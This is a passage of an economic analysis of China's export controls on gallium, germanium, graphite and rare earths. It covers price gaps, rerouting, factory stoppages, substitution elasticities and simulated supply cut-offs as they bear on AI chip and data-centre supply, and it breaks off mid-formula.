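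The other part covers renting, because a Chinese firm that cannot import an accelerator could use one in a foreign data centre over the internet. Exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of computing power, on the BIS measure described above. That is about 760 H200s at 15,800 points each, a small cluster by current standards. Linked data centres count as one, and operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule has no minimum share of American content, so in that respect it is stricter than No. 61, which has a 0.1 percent threshold.

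The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also negotiated the truce, so the same officials who wanted Chinese minerals were willing to risk losing them. Domestic politics probably played a part. AsiaOne's report links the tightening to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a Trump ally who stepped down that month after a scandal.

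In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned the rule as coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures. But on 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension of No. 46's second clause to 27 January, which kept gallium and germanium exports to the United States possible. In the preceding several years, China had often responded to new American controls within days by imposing a new materials control of its own.

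The restraint may not last. The two leaders expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and the Chinese government has reason to wait until then if it wants something from the meeting. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned brief of 1 December, describes the April 2025 licences as still in force, and China had announced no materials measure in reply to the chip rule by that date. If neither government acts before the two suspensions end on 10 January, the affiliates rule and China's October 2025 controls will both return.

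## What prices, shipments and factories showed

China's customs service publishes monthly exports by product and destination, and agencies such as Argus report prices inside and outside the country. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, combined these records for all four materials. It compared average monthly exports before each control with the average afterwards, up to October 2025. Later customs figures and price reports extend the record to November 2026.

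The table's figures for export changes and peak rises in European prices come from Wachtmeister. The last column shows the price outside China divided by the price inside China, using reports from September to November 2026.

| Material and start of licensing | Change in Chinese exports | Peak rise in European price, to late 2025 | Foreign price ÷ Chinese price, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal, August 2023 | −66% | 365% | 8.5 to 12 |
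| Germanium, August 2023 | −60% | 400% | about 2 |
| Natural flake graphite, December 2023 | +2% | 15% | – |
| Spherical graphite, December 2023 | −19% | – | – |
| Rare-earth magnets, April 2025 | +25% | – | – |
| Dysprosium oxide, April 2025 | −29% | 289% | about 20 |
| Yttrium oxide, April 2025 | −50% | – | 125 to 185 |

China squeezed exports of raw gallium, germanium and the heavy rare-earth oxides for years, while most graphite and finished magnets were soon moving again.

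### Gallium and germanium

Exports of gallium metal stopped when licensing began and resumed slowly that October. The 66 percent fall is an average for January 2024 to October 2025. Exports were close to zero in 2025, so the 2024 average must have been about 60 percent of the old level. Licensing on its own therefore cut exports by about two-fifths. The near-total halt followed Announcement No. 46 of December 2024, although that notice banned sales only to the United States.

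China's gallium shipments to the United States and the Netherlands ended in August 2023, 16 months before China formally banned exports to the United States. Wachtmeister counts both halts as de facto bans. China could have stopped shipments to the Netherlands in response to Dutch export limits on lithography machines. But the Netherlands had been taking most of China's gallium exports, probably because traders store the metal in Rotterdam and resell it. Traders cannot complete a Chinese export licence application without naming the final user, so shipments might have stopped even without a dispute with the Dutch.

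Japan lost its supply later. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence, and in January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan. No gallium arrived for four months. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reported that China sent Japan 6,000 kilograms in May, its only gallium exports that month. Asia Times found that Japan again received none in June. China had suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States six months before the May shipment, but American buyers received none directly that month.

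Six tonnes of gallium is less than 1 percent of world output, but it would be enough for about 46 gigawatts of data centres. This assumes that gallium nitride power converters need 130 kilograms per gigawatt, which is a rough engineering estimate.

The price gap opened at once, has lasted more than three years, and widened during a truce that was supposed to ease trade. The price of gallium in Rotterdam rose 43 percent within a month of the 2023 announcement, and by early 2024 it was nearly twice the price in China, according to CSIS. In September 2026 Asia Times put the price at about $2,100 a kilogram in Western warehouses and $247 in China. By November the foreign price was 12 times the Chinese one, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha.

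The controls explain less of the rise in germanium prices. Much of the European increase happened about a year after licensing began, when the Chinese price was also rising. The two prices diverged after the December 2024 ban, and by September 2026 germanium cost more than $6,000 a kilogram outside China and about $3,100 inside. Belgium, home of the refiner Umicore, bought much more Chinese germanium after licensing began, then received none from May 2025.

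### Graphite, magnets and rare-earth oxides

Graphite buyers stocked up in November 2023, the last month before licensing, and exports then dipped. Shipments of natural flake were back to normal by mid-2024. The average export price fell 30 percent for flake and 45 percent for artificial graphite, because electric-car sales had grown more slowly than expected and graphite has more suppliers than gallium. European flake prices rose about 15 percent in the first half-year and then began to fall.

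Battery-grade graphite did not recover as fully. China sent the United States no spherical graphite after May 2025, and exports of the coated form fell to almost nothing. Exports of flake to India also stopped when licensing began, and Wachtmeister gives no reason. India was a major buyer but had no part in the chip dispute, so officials were evidently using the licences for other purposes as well.

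Magnet exports fell 73 percent in May 2025, the month after licensing began, and recovered by July and August. The 25 percent increase in the table is an average that leaves out the first three months, which Wachtmeister treated as a transition. Car plants stopped during those months, so the average omits the worst of the episode. Supply remained uneven afterwards. The United States received 512 tonnes of magnets in August 2026, 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

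Exports of the oxides that other countries need to make their own magnets and coatings did not recover. Dysprosium oxide began shipping in quantity only in August 2025, and nearly all of it went to South Korea. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, according to 王. The United States received about 60 tonnes in March 2026, none in May or June, and a little in July. Some Chinese suppliers with licences still refused to ship because they feared a buyer would resell to a restricted user, which accounts for part of the gap between China's promises and its deliveries.

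Much of the fall in Japan's rare-earth supply from China was due to politics. China's rare-earth exports to Japan fell 51 percent in the first half of 2026, while its total rare-earth exports fell 16 percent.

The resulting yttrium prices are far higher outside China than inside it. On 10 November 2026 Bloomberg reported Argus figures of about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. A week later the North American price was about $1.65 million a tonne, or 185 times the Chinese price, according to figures from the investment firm Sprott in ChinaTechNews' *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

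### Reading the prices and the customs codes

AI demand could have raised these prices even without China's export controls. Argus Media's *AI-Driven Demand Surge for Minor Metals* lists gallium, germanium and indium among the metals that data centres need more of. But higher demand alone would raise prices everywhere, because traders would ship metal out of China until the price gap covered only transport and tax. A large gap can last for years only if something restricts trade between the two markets, so the ratio of foreign to Chinese prices is a better measure of the controls than the foreign price alone.

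By that test, the controls explain nearly all of gallium's rise. CSIS figures imply that gallium cost less than $275 a kilogram in Rotterdam before the controls, close to the Chinese price in September 2026. For germanium, the controls account for only about half of the current foreign price, and the rest reflects whatever also raised prices inside China.

The ratio of the gallium price outside China to the price inside it somewhat overstates how much the controls raised world prices. The Chinese price fell partly because the country's solar industry had moved away from technologies that need gallium, and metal that exporters cannot sell abroad also pushes the domestic price down. Western buyers widened the gap by stockpiling and paying extra for non-Chinese metal. If China lifted its controls, the world price would probably settle somewhat above the present Chinese price.

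Quotations are also unreliable when there are few sales, because a few desperate buyers can set the price. Ramón Barúa, chief executive of the mining company Aclara, thinks the yttrium now on sale outside China is probably stock from before the controls, and nobody knows how much remains. Japan's customs records cover actual purchases, and they show that the average price Japan paid for yttrium oxide in September 2026 was 64 times that of a year earlier. The increase is therefore real, even if the European quotation overstates what most buyers pay.

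Customs values on their own can mislead in the opposite direction, making it look as if the controls had lowered gallium prices. The average value of China's gallium exports fell 19 percent while European spot prices rose more than fourfold. The customs figure averages every shipment at the Chinese port, including sales under old contracts, and most of the shipments came in 2024, before the steepest price rises.

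Customs codes obscure much of the trade that matters for AI. Official figures put US gallium consumption at about 20 tonnes a year, but CSIS estimates up to 200 tonnes once it counts the gallium inside imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. A cut in China's exports of the metal is therefore weak evidence of how much gallium leaves the country inside finished parts. One code covers neodymium magnets for every purpose, from car seats to wafer stages. The code for artificial graphite likewise covers both the pure, dense grades that need a licence and ordinary grades that did not need one when controls began, so the 19 percent rise in artificial graphite exports does not show that silicon-crystal growers got the grades they need.

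Two countries' records of the same trade can also disagree. Chinese customs recorded no dysprosium exports to Japan between November 2025 and May 2026, according to the Thai news service RYT9's *ญี่ปุ่นเผชิญวิกฤตแร่หายาก หลังจีนจำกัดส่งออกต่อเนื่อง* (2026). Japanese figures in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) show no dysprosium imports from China in January, February, May or June, which implies that some arrived in March or April. Slow shipping, different product codes or a detour through another country could explain the mismatch.

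### Rerouting through third countries

Researchers look for rerouting by comparing records for signs such as an importer that suddenly buys from a country with no refinery, or an exporter whose sales to a small market jump when a large market closes. Hong Kong's purchases of Chinese germanium, which had been fairly high, ended when licensing began. Wachtmeister suggests that most of that metal had been re-exported to countries that later faced restrictions.

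The clearest figures on rerouting to the United States are for antimony, which No. 46 also banned, though it is not one of the four materials. Reuters counted about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides entering the United States between December 2024 and April 2025 from Thailand and Mexico, neither of which mines much antimony. That was more than in almost the previous three years combined.

CSIS reports that about 60 percent of the feedstock for Japan's gallium refining was primary metal from China and 40 percent was scrap. If Japanese refiners use the same mix for all customers, roughly three-fifths of the gallium that Americans kept buying from them after direct imports from China ended was Chinese. Since No. 46, a refiner could lose its only large source of metal by serving the small American market.

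The yttrium figures allow an estimate of how much rerouting replaced. Japan imported 294 tonnes of yttrium oxide from all countries in the first nine months of 2026, about 70 percent less than a year earlier, so the 2025 total was about 980 tonnes. Subtracting China's exports in each year leaves the amount from everyone else:

2025: 980 − 887 ≈ 93 tonnes

2026: 294 − 18 = 276 tonnes

Other suppliers added about 183 tonnes, which replaced roughly a fifth of the 869 tonnes that Japan lost from China. The calculation combines Chinese and Japanese records and uses a rounded percentage, so the true share could be from an eighth to a little over a quarter. Japan turned mainly to South Korea and the United States, which separate very little yttrium, so much of the extra supply was probably Chinese material exported earlier or under another buyer's licence.

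Prices also indicate that leakage was limited. A smuggler who moved a tonne of gallium from China to Europe in September 2026 could have made about $1.85 million before costs. If smuggling were easy, enough people would have done it to close the price gap, but the gap has grown. In May 2025 China brought together more than ten ministries, including its main intelligence agency, to stop smuggling and transshipment. Gallium prices in Europe rose again that summer and autumn, as they would if the crackdown worked. Even so, one leaked tonne would be enough for the power converters in more than seven gigawatts of data centres.

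### Factories that stopped

China's April 2025 licensing rules for rare-earth exports disrupted car makers within weeks. In May, Ford closed its Chicago Explorer plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. Suzuki halted production of its Swift car from late May into June. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts makers, said on 4 June that several plants and production lines had shut and that Chinese authorities seemed to have granted only about a quarter of several hundred licence applications. Magnet exports had recovered by early August, and the stoppages ended.

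The disruption was short partly because car makers keep few parts in stock, so they stopped production early and complained loudly, and their governments made magnets the centre of the negotiations.

Yttrium shortages have lasted longer. In February 2026 two North American coating makers told Reuters that they had paused part of their production. One kept its remaining yttrium for large customers such as engine makers and turned away small and foreign buyers. The other stopped selling some products containing yttria when its stock ran out. In May Reuters reported that a large American company with civilian and military business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get rare-earth licences.

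By July, Japanese corporate filings showed that the shortage was beginning to affect the wider economy, according to Sugiyama and Suzuki's *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026). Japanese officials and trading executives gave the October warnings that yttrium would run short within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied that supplies were so low. Japan keeps the size of its rare-metal reserve secret, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. The officials had a reason to stress the danger because they wanted American help in persuading Beijing to ease the controls, and the minister had a reason to calm buyers.

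### AI chips and data centres

There appears to be no documented case, from August 2023 to early December 2026, of a shortage of gallium, germanium, rare earths or graphite delaying AI chip production or the opening of a data centre, though some shortages have come close to doing so.

Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese metals company, makes yttrium coating material for chipmaking equipment. In April 2026 it opened a sales office in the Chinese city of Shenyang, planning to buy yttrium in China, process it in Japan and sell the coating material to Chinese customers. By August, the company's president said it had no yttrium to spare for export to China and might have to close the new office. The shortage threatened the company's Chinese customers first. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, said in the autumn that its production was unaffected.

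Makers of optical parts report delays and added expense. Iwan Davies of IQE, a British company that grows compound semiconductor wafers, told Asia Times that gallium, germanium and indium phosphide were slow to leave China. Ian Croston of Lumentum, an American maker of lasers for data centres, said the company had to work around Chinese restrictions "all the time". Chip companies in both countries said they could still get enough supplies, but with more paperwork and at higher prices.

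Lumentum does face a serious shortage, but of indium phosphide. Its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in July 2026 that the shortage could become worse than the one in memory chips, and that Lumentum and its rival Coherent together could not meet demand from Nvidia and other large customers. Since China's licensing began, the price of indium has risen from about $250 to $805 a kilogram. But Lumentum buys most of its indium phosphide wafers from Japanese companies, and its orders have grown from hundreds of lasers to hundreds of millions. Demand on that scale would have exceeded supply even without export controls. This is the best evidence of a material holding back AI hardware, though indium is not one of the four materials and the controls are probably a secondary cause.

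Another candidate is tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit tungsten wiring. By June 2026 its price had reportedly risen more than 200 percent as Japanese producers prepared to cut output (Read 2026, *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200%*). China restricts tungsten as well. A government might slow chip production more by restricting this gas than by restricting gallium, at least while the gas was in short supply.

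Three years of gallium controls and a severe yttrium shortage have not stopped any AI chip plant, partly because the amounts needed are small enough to be affordable even at high prices. At $2,100 a kilogram, the gallium for a gigawatt of data-centre power converters would cost about $270,000, in a project worth tens of billions of dollars. Coating one square metre of etching-chamber parts takes about $1,200 of yttria, even at November's North American price. The suppliers that rationed yttrium also put their biggest customers first.

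Stocks can also delay the effects of a shortage. Several firms handle the material between the raw oxide and a chip plant, and each may hold some in reserve. A shortage can therefore exist for months before the last buyer notices, so Kioxia's unaffected production in November shows only that upstream reserves had not run out. The magnet shortage of 2025 ended too soon to exhaust the stocks of slower-moving industries, and the yttrium halt had lasted about a year at that point.

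Companies may also have had delays that nobody attributed to materials. Wang (2026) reported in *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* that rapid investment in chip plants had lengthened delivery times for specialised parts. If one of those parts were late because its maker lacked a magnet or a coating, the customer would see only another delay. Companies seldom explain such delays in public, and admitting a shortage could encourage Beijing to prolong it. The lack of a documented case is therefore good evidence that the controls have not caused a large, visible cut in AI compute, but weak evidence that they have caused no delays.

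## How easily users substitute

Gallium has cost up to twelve times as much outside China as inside it, yet data-centre builders have kept buying lasers and power converters. Either the makers of those parts can manage with less gallium, or they have so far found enough of it. Price records are not enough to tell which is true, and a deeper cut in supply would have very different effects in each case.

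The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily users can replace one input with others. It is the percentage by which use of an input falls, relative to the other inputs, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. If σ is zero, makers must use inputs in fixed proportions, so a maker with half the material makes half the product. If σ is below one, use falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so users spend more on the input relative to the others as it becomes scarcer, and if σ is above one, they spend relatively less.

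### A small cost share protects only up to a point

Suppose a material's share θ of the cost of a piece of hardware is 0.01 percent. By the cost-share rule, a 1 percent rise in its price then raises the hardware's unit cost by θ percent, or 0.0001 percent. If the price multiplies by k, the unit cost rises by at most

θ × (k − 1)

because a maker that left its recipe unchanged would pay exactly that much more. Gallium at twelve times the old price would add 0.11 percent. Even yttrium oxide at 185 times the price would add only 1.8 percent. No chipmaker would close a plant over either.

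The rule assumes that the maker can still buy the material. To see what happens when it can't, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [θ × X^ρ + (1 − θ) × Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, X the material and Z everything else, each set to 1 before the cut. Take σ = 0.1, which means that even a doubling of the price would reduce use by only about 7 percent. Then ρ = −9. If the maker loses half the material and keeps everything else:

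0.5^(−9) = 512

0.0001 × 512 + 0.9999 = 1.0511

Y = 1.0511^(−1/9) ≈ 0.994

Output falls by about 0.6 percent. If the maker loses 90 percent:

0.1^(−9) = 1,000,000,000

0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.9999 ≈ 100,001

Y = 100,001^(−1/9) ≈ 0.278

Output falls by about 72 percent.

A material's small cost share grows in a shortage. When a maker loses half of the material, each remaining unit becomes 1,024 times as valuable relative to other inputs, and the material's cost share rises from 0.01 percent to about 5 percent. The turning point comes when about 36 percent of the material is left. Output is then down by 7 percent, and from there it falls almost in proportion to the material. If the initial cost share were ten times smaller, the turning point would move only to 28 percent.

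The elasticity matters far more. The table keeps the cost share at 0.01 percent and changes only σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if half the material goes | If 90% goes | If 99% goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 72% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 16% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 1% |
| 0.93 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

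Simulations of a cut-off take the elasticity of substitution as an input, so their results are only as reliable as the evidence for it. An analyst who assumes an elasticity of 0.1 will predict that a 90 percent cut causes a collapse, while one who assumes 0.5 will predict little effect.

### Tracing rare earths through industry

The most thorough evidence comes from the rare-earth price spike that followed China's 2010 restrictions. Alfaro and colleagues (revised March 2026) studied how the spike affected industries that use rare earths, in China and elsewhere.

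Ordinary industry statistics group rare earths into a broad category of inorganic chemicals, so the economists had to build their own input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. They started with the 2012 US table, which has 405 industry groups, and added USGS estimates of the rare earths in products that Americans bought in 2010. USGS had obtained some of these estimates by taking the products apart. The economists converted tonnes to dollars using prices for each element, then counted indirect purchases too, such as the neodymium in a magnet inside a motor that another factory buys. Storage batteries needed the most, at $6.93 of rare earths for every $1,000 of final demand, compared with 53 cents for turbines and 41 cents for motor vehicle parts.

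Dollars alone do not show how badly an industry needs an element, so the exposure measure also takes account of how hard each one is to replace:

exposure of industry s = Σ (requirement for element e in industry s × difficulty of replacing e)

The difficulty score runs from 0, for an element with perfect substitutes, to 100, for one with none. It comes from expert assessments of the technology available in 2008, before the price spike could influence them. Dysprosium scores among the highest and samarium among the lowest.

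The table covers AI hardware poorly. It includes lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium, neodymium and dysprosium, but not yttrium, so the linings of etching chambers are missing. It also leaves out phosphors and diodes, because the high prices of europium and terbium made their dollar values too uncertain. It connects rare earths to computing mainly through magnets, and some of those links are assumptions. For example, it assumes that magnets make up everything disk-drive makers buy from the industry that includes magnet makers, but only a sixteenth of what computer makers buy from it. *The Rare-Earth Footprint of the Global Economy* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the table with 2017 data and checks it against companies' descriptions of their own business, which support the general ranking of industries.

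### Patents and exports after the price spike

Alfaro and colleagues measured innovation by collecting about 30,000 patents that mentioned rare earths. They used a large language model to assign each patent to an industry and to identify those that made rare-earth use more efficient or replaced rare earths. In one of these patents, the Korean company Daesung Electric redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare-earth magnet, citing the recent price rise.

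The study then compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones, before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed gained 7.4 percent more of these patents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12 percent. Inside China, where rare earths stayed cheap, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison controls for each industry's total patenting, so a general boom in an area such as car technology should not produce the result. The surge also faded after China lifted its quotas in 2015, whereas a long-term shift towards electric cars and wind turbines would have sustained it.

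Outside China, exports also grew faster in more exposed industries. From 2010 to 2018, exports from an industry one standard deviation more exposed grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, relative to less exposed industries in the same country and to 2002 to 2009. Over nine years, that adds up to about 3 percent more exports. The gain came mostly from larger quantities, not higher prices. It was strongest in Europe and Japan, while the estimate for the United States was small and could easily be zero.

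The export result is weaker evidence than the patents. It compares industries with one another, so it cannot show that the restrictions helped foreign industry as a whole. The years before 2010 include the 2009 recession, when sales of cars and machinery collapsed, so some of the apparent gain could be the ordinary recovery of industries that use magnets. Measuring each industry's export growth against that of the same industry in China removes worldwide swings and still leaves a clear gain, but this comparison also reflects anything that slowed Chinese exporters.

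### The estimated elasticities

No country publishes how much each industry spends on rare earths, so Alfaro and colleagues could not estimate elasticities in the usual way, from changes in spending. They inferred them from the patents. If an industry has trouble replacing rare earths, a higher price makes rare-earth-saving inventions more profitable. If it can replace them easily, inventors do better by improving whatever takes their place. The study therefore related the ratio of rare-earth patents to other patents, A_R ÷ A_L, to the price of rare earths relative to wages, w_R ÷ w_L:

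log(A_R ÷ A_L) = β × log(w_R ÷ w_L) + a constant for each industry + an error term

A positive β means an elasticity below one. The model converts β into σ, which describes substitution between rare earths and skill-adjusted labour. The weight in the last column measures how much the industry's production function depends on rare earths.

| Industry | Elasticity | Weight of rare earths (out of 100,000) |
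|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 0.77 | 97 |
| Basic and fabricated metals | 0.83 | 125 |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.84 | 10 |
| Mining, oil and coal | 0.88 | 47 |
| Computers and electronics | 0.93 | 31 |
| Chemicals | 0.94 | 1 |
| Glass, cement and other minerals | 0.95 | 5 |
| Machinery | 0.99 | 47 |
| Food, drink and tobacco | 1.18 | 5 |
| Wood and paper | 1.19 | 3 |
| Furniture and miscellaneous | 1.31 | 2 |
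| Textiles | 1.39 | 4 |

Industries that use more rare earths generally find them harder to replace, which is why the price spike led to so many patents in those industries. The elasticity for computers and electronics, 0.93, looks reassuring only because it is an average. In the production function above, it implies that a factory could lose 99 percent of a material and still make 99.9 percent of its output, which laser makers could not do with gallium or magnet makers with neodymium.

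The economists give reasons to think their estimates are too high. Each industry is broad enough to include products that use no rare earths, and the estimates also count customers who switch products, such as from electric cars to petrol ones. When the economists estimated vehicle motors and permanent magnets separately, they found lower elasticities. Correcting for the effect of innovation on rare-earth prices also lowered the estimate for transport equipment from 0.77 to 0.59.

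### Fixed and adapting technology

To estimate how much innovation reduced the harm from export restrictions, Alfaro and colleagues put their estimates into a model of world trade. They imposed a Chinese export tax that tripled the foreign price of rare earths relative to the Chinese price, about the average gap from 2010 to 2012. They ran the model once with technology held fixed and once with firms free to redirect their research. The changes below are in total consumption.

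| | Technology fixed | Technology adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |

Adaptation removes about three-quarters of both the loss abroad and China's gain. The finding depends partly on the model's set-up, because the economists tuned the strength of its innovation response to match the patent data. In a separate run, they cut the world supply of rare earths by 20 percent without a tax. China lost along with everyone else, because users everywhere learned to need less.

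The fixed-technology case is a poor guide to the first months of an embargo. It freezes research but keeps the same elasticities of 0.77 to 1.39, so firms in the model can still replace rare earths with relative ease. The tax also raises the price of rare earths but leaves them on sale to anyone who will pay it. The model does not include a refusal to sell to a particular chip-equipment maker.

In slides from March 2026, Alfaro and colleagues suggest that export limits on other critical inputs could backfire in the same way, and give American restrictions on AI chips for China as an example. That could happen, since a Chinese developer short of chips has a strong reason to find ways to use fewer. But the study contains no data on AI chips, which are a large part of an AI developer's costs, whereas rare earths are a small part of the cost of a car.

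### Using less of an element, seldom dropping it

When a material becomes expensive, users mostly keep using it but put less in each product. Akimitsu calls this "thrifting" and gives copper as an example. Aluminium can replace copper in many uses, and the industry long expected a mass switch once copper cost three times as much as aluminium. Copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much for most of the past five years, but the mass switch has not happened.

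For magnets, Akimitsu cites the US Department of Energy, which estimates that if prices doubled, manufacturers would put about 43 percent less heavy rare earth into some types. That implies an elasticity of

−ln(0.57) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 0.8

which is close to the figure Alfaro and colleagues obtained for transport equipment by an entirely different route. The agreement is encouraging for magnets. It also shows the limit of thrifting, since 57 percent of the dysprosium and terbium would remain.

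IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* describes how manufacturers achieve such savings by redesigning magnets and the machines that use them. They change the structure at the boundaries between a magnet's crystal grains so that it needs less dysprosium to resist demagnetisation, and they cool motors better so that the magnets need less protection from heat. Wind-turbine makers can add a gearbox, which allows a smaller generator to do the same work with as little as a tenth of the rare earth.

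The size of the long-run saving is less certain than it appears. Akimitsu puts rare-earth use per unit nearly 30 percent below its 2010 level. The IEA reports a similar fall of 30 percent from 2010, but in Japan's total rare-earth demand, after government and industry worked together to reduce it. Total demand can fall because factories close or move abroad, even if each product contains as much as before. Worldwide, demand for the four main magnet elements has doubled since 2015, so any saving per product has not reduced global demand.

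According to the IEA, some magnet makers began replacing dysprosium and terbium with gadolinium or holmium after China's controls of April 2025. Firms can therefore change materials within a year when they already know an alternative. The switch does little to reduce their dependence on China, however, because gadolinium was on the same April list and China added holmium in October 2025, though it has since suspended the October measure.

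### From industry averages to a chip plant

An average elasticity of 0.93 for electronics is weak evidence about the uses that matter most to AI compute. If a tenth of the industry's rare-earth use had an elasticity of 0.1 and the rest had an elasticity of 1.02, the average would still be 0.93. Chip tools and their spare parts could easily be in the tenth with the low elasticity.

Users who cannot substitute can still benefit when others can. Suppose chip-tool makers use 1 percent of a material and cannot use less, while all other users have an elasticity of 0.8, and supply falls by 90 percent. If officials cut every user's supply by the same proportion, the tool makers would lose nine-tenths of their output. If the material went to the highest bidder, the price would rise about twentyfold, other users would cut back to 9 percent of their previous purchases, and the tool makers would get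 all they needed. If the material had made up 0.01 percent of their costs, those costs would rise by about 0.2 percent. Refusing licences to the tool makers by name would remove the protection that bidding gives them.

The Alfaro estimates are also hard to apply to short cut-offs, because the patents and exports in the study cover nine years and a patent is only an early step towards a changed product. Oxford Economics' *policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare earth magnet prices* notes that reducing heavy rare earths in each product takes investment and technical qualification, the testing by which a customer approves a changed part. Before a chip plant can resume full-scale production with a new chamber lining, it must run test wafers, check for stray particles and compare the share of working chips before and after the change. In a six-month cut-off, the elasticity to use for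 such a part is probably close to zero unless the plant has already approved an alternative. The estimates are still informative about restrictions that last five years or more.

Their estimates also cover only rare earths. For gallium, the elasticity can be roughly estimated from the 66 percent fall in Chinese exports and the 365 percent peak rise in the European price. It would be about 0.7 if use outside China fell as much as exports did, and about 0.15 if stocks, scrap and rerouted metal limited the fall in use to a fifth. Even this range is uncertain, because stockpiling pushed the price up. For an input with a cost share of 0.01 percent, a 90 percent cut in supply would reduce output by less than a tenth of a percent at an elasticity of 0.7, but by well over a quarter at 0.15.

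Since China announced its controls, makers of lasers and power converters have had more than three years to test alternatives to gallium, and makers of yttria-lined parts have had about 20 months to test alternatives to yttria. But preparation costs money, and firms do not always seem to keep it up, since patenting of ways to use less rare earth declined once prices had fallen.

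## Simulations of a cut-off

No government has yet halted all exports of any of the four materials for a full year, so economists use models to estimate how much supply would be lost, how far prices would rise, which factories would cut output, and how much gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) would fall.

### From lost exports to a new price

In 2024, economists at USGS published a model of what the United States would lose if China stopped exporting gallium or germanium for a year. They used data from 2021 and 2022, before the controls began.

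They first estimated how much supply a cut-off would remove. Customs codes hide much of the gallium trade, so they compared the metal entering the world's refineries and factories with the metal leaving them, and treated the gaps as unrecorded trade. They concluded that China exported 185 tonnes of gallium in 2022 as metal, wafers and scrap, and imported 26 tonnes, so a complete stop would remove 159 tonnes. It would remove 35 tonnes of germanium.

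Next they subtracted what buyers could take from stocks and allowed for what other producers could add. Germanium stocks outside China could cover up to 58 percent of the lost exports. For gallium, the economists counted on extra output from idle plants. Producers outside China made 10 tonnes of primary gallium in 2022 but had capacity for 124 tonnes, including closed plants in Germany and Kazakhstan.

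The new price then depends on two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand, εD, is the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply, εS, is the matching change in production. If n is the share of the old supply that is missing after buyers use their stocks, and k is the new price divided by the old, the market settles where

n = k^εS − k^εD

For gallium, the published results imply

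2.58^0.40 − 2.58^(−0.53) ≈ 1.46 − 0.60 ≈ 0.86

Buyers outside China lose 86 percent of their usual supply. Other producers replace 46 percentage points of that loss, which leaves buyers 40 percent short.

| | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese net exports removed | 159 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| Elasticity of demand | −0.53 | −0.245 |
| Elasticity of supply | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Fall in quantity available outside China | 39.5% | 5.5% |
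| New price ÷ old price | about 2.6 | 1.26 |
| Loss of US GDP | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Range of GDP loss | $1.7 to $8.2 billion | $0.01 to $1.1 billion |

The economists estimated the elasticities from past prices and quantities, and some of the estimates are weak. The demand elasticity for gallium comes from 50 observations of world consumption by application and has a standard error of 0.31, so the true value could be close to zero or above one in absolute value. The germanium estimate comes from 33 observations of US consumption.

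### Chip factories and the whole economy

USGS used an input-output table of 405 US industries to trace the shortage through the economy. It assigned gallium to the semiconductor industry and estimated what share of that industry's output contains the metal. If the share were 10 percent, a 39.5 percent shortage of gallium would cut the industry's output by about 4 percent. A program then searched for the pattern of production that fit the smaller supply while changing sales and incomes across all industries as little as possible.

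The gallium loss of $3.1 billion is about 0.013 percent of US GDP. The semiconductor industry bears 46.5 percent of it, or about $1.4 billion, and the rest falls on many other industries, including makers of circuit boards, car electronics and computers. If China stopped exporting both metals, the loss would be $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 to $9.0 billion. This is slightly less than the sum of the two separate losses because some industries use both metals. The ranges come from varying the main assumptions and are not statistical confidence intervals.

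Higher prices account for only 6 percent of the gallium loss. Nearly all the loss comes from chips that factories cannot make, which fits the earlier point that a material that makes up a tiny share of costs does harm mainly when buyers cannot get it.

The same results show how a small national loss can hide a large one in a single sector. If an industry makes up a fraction w of GDP and loses a fraction l of its output, the direct national loss is

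w × l

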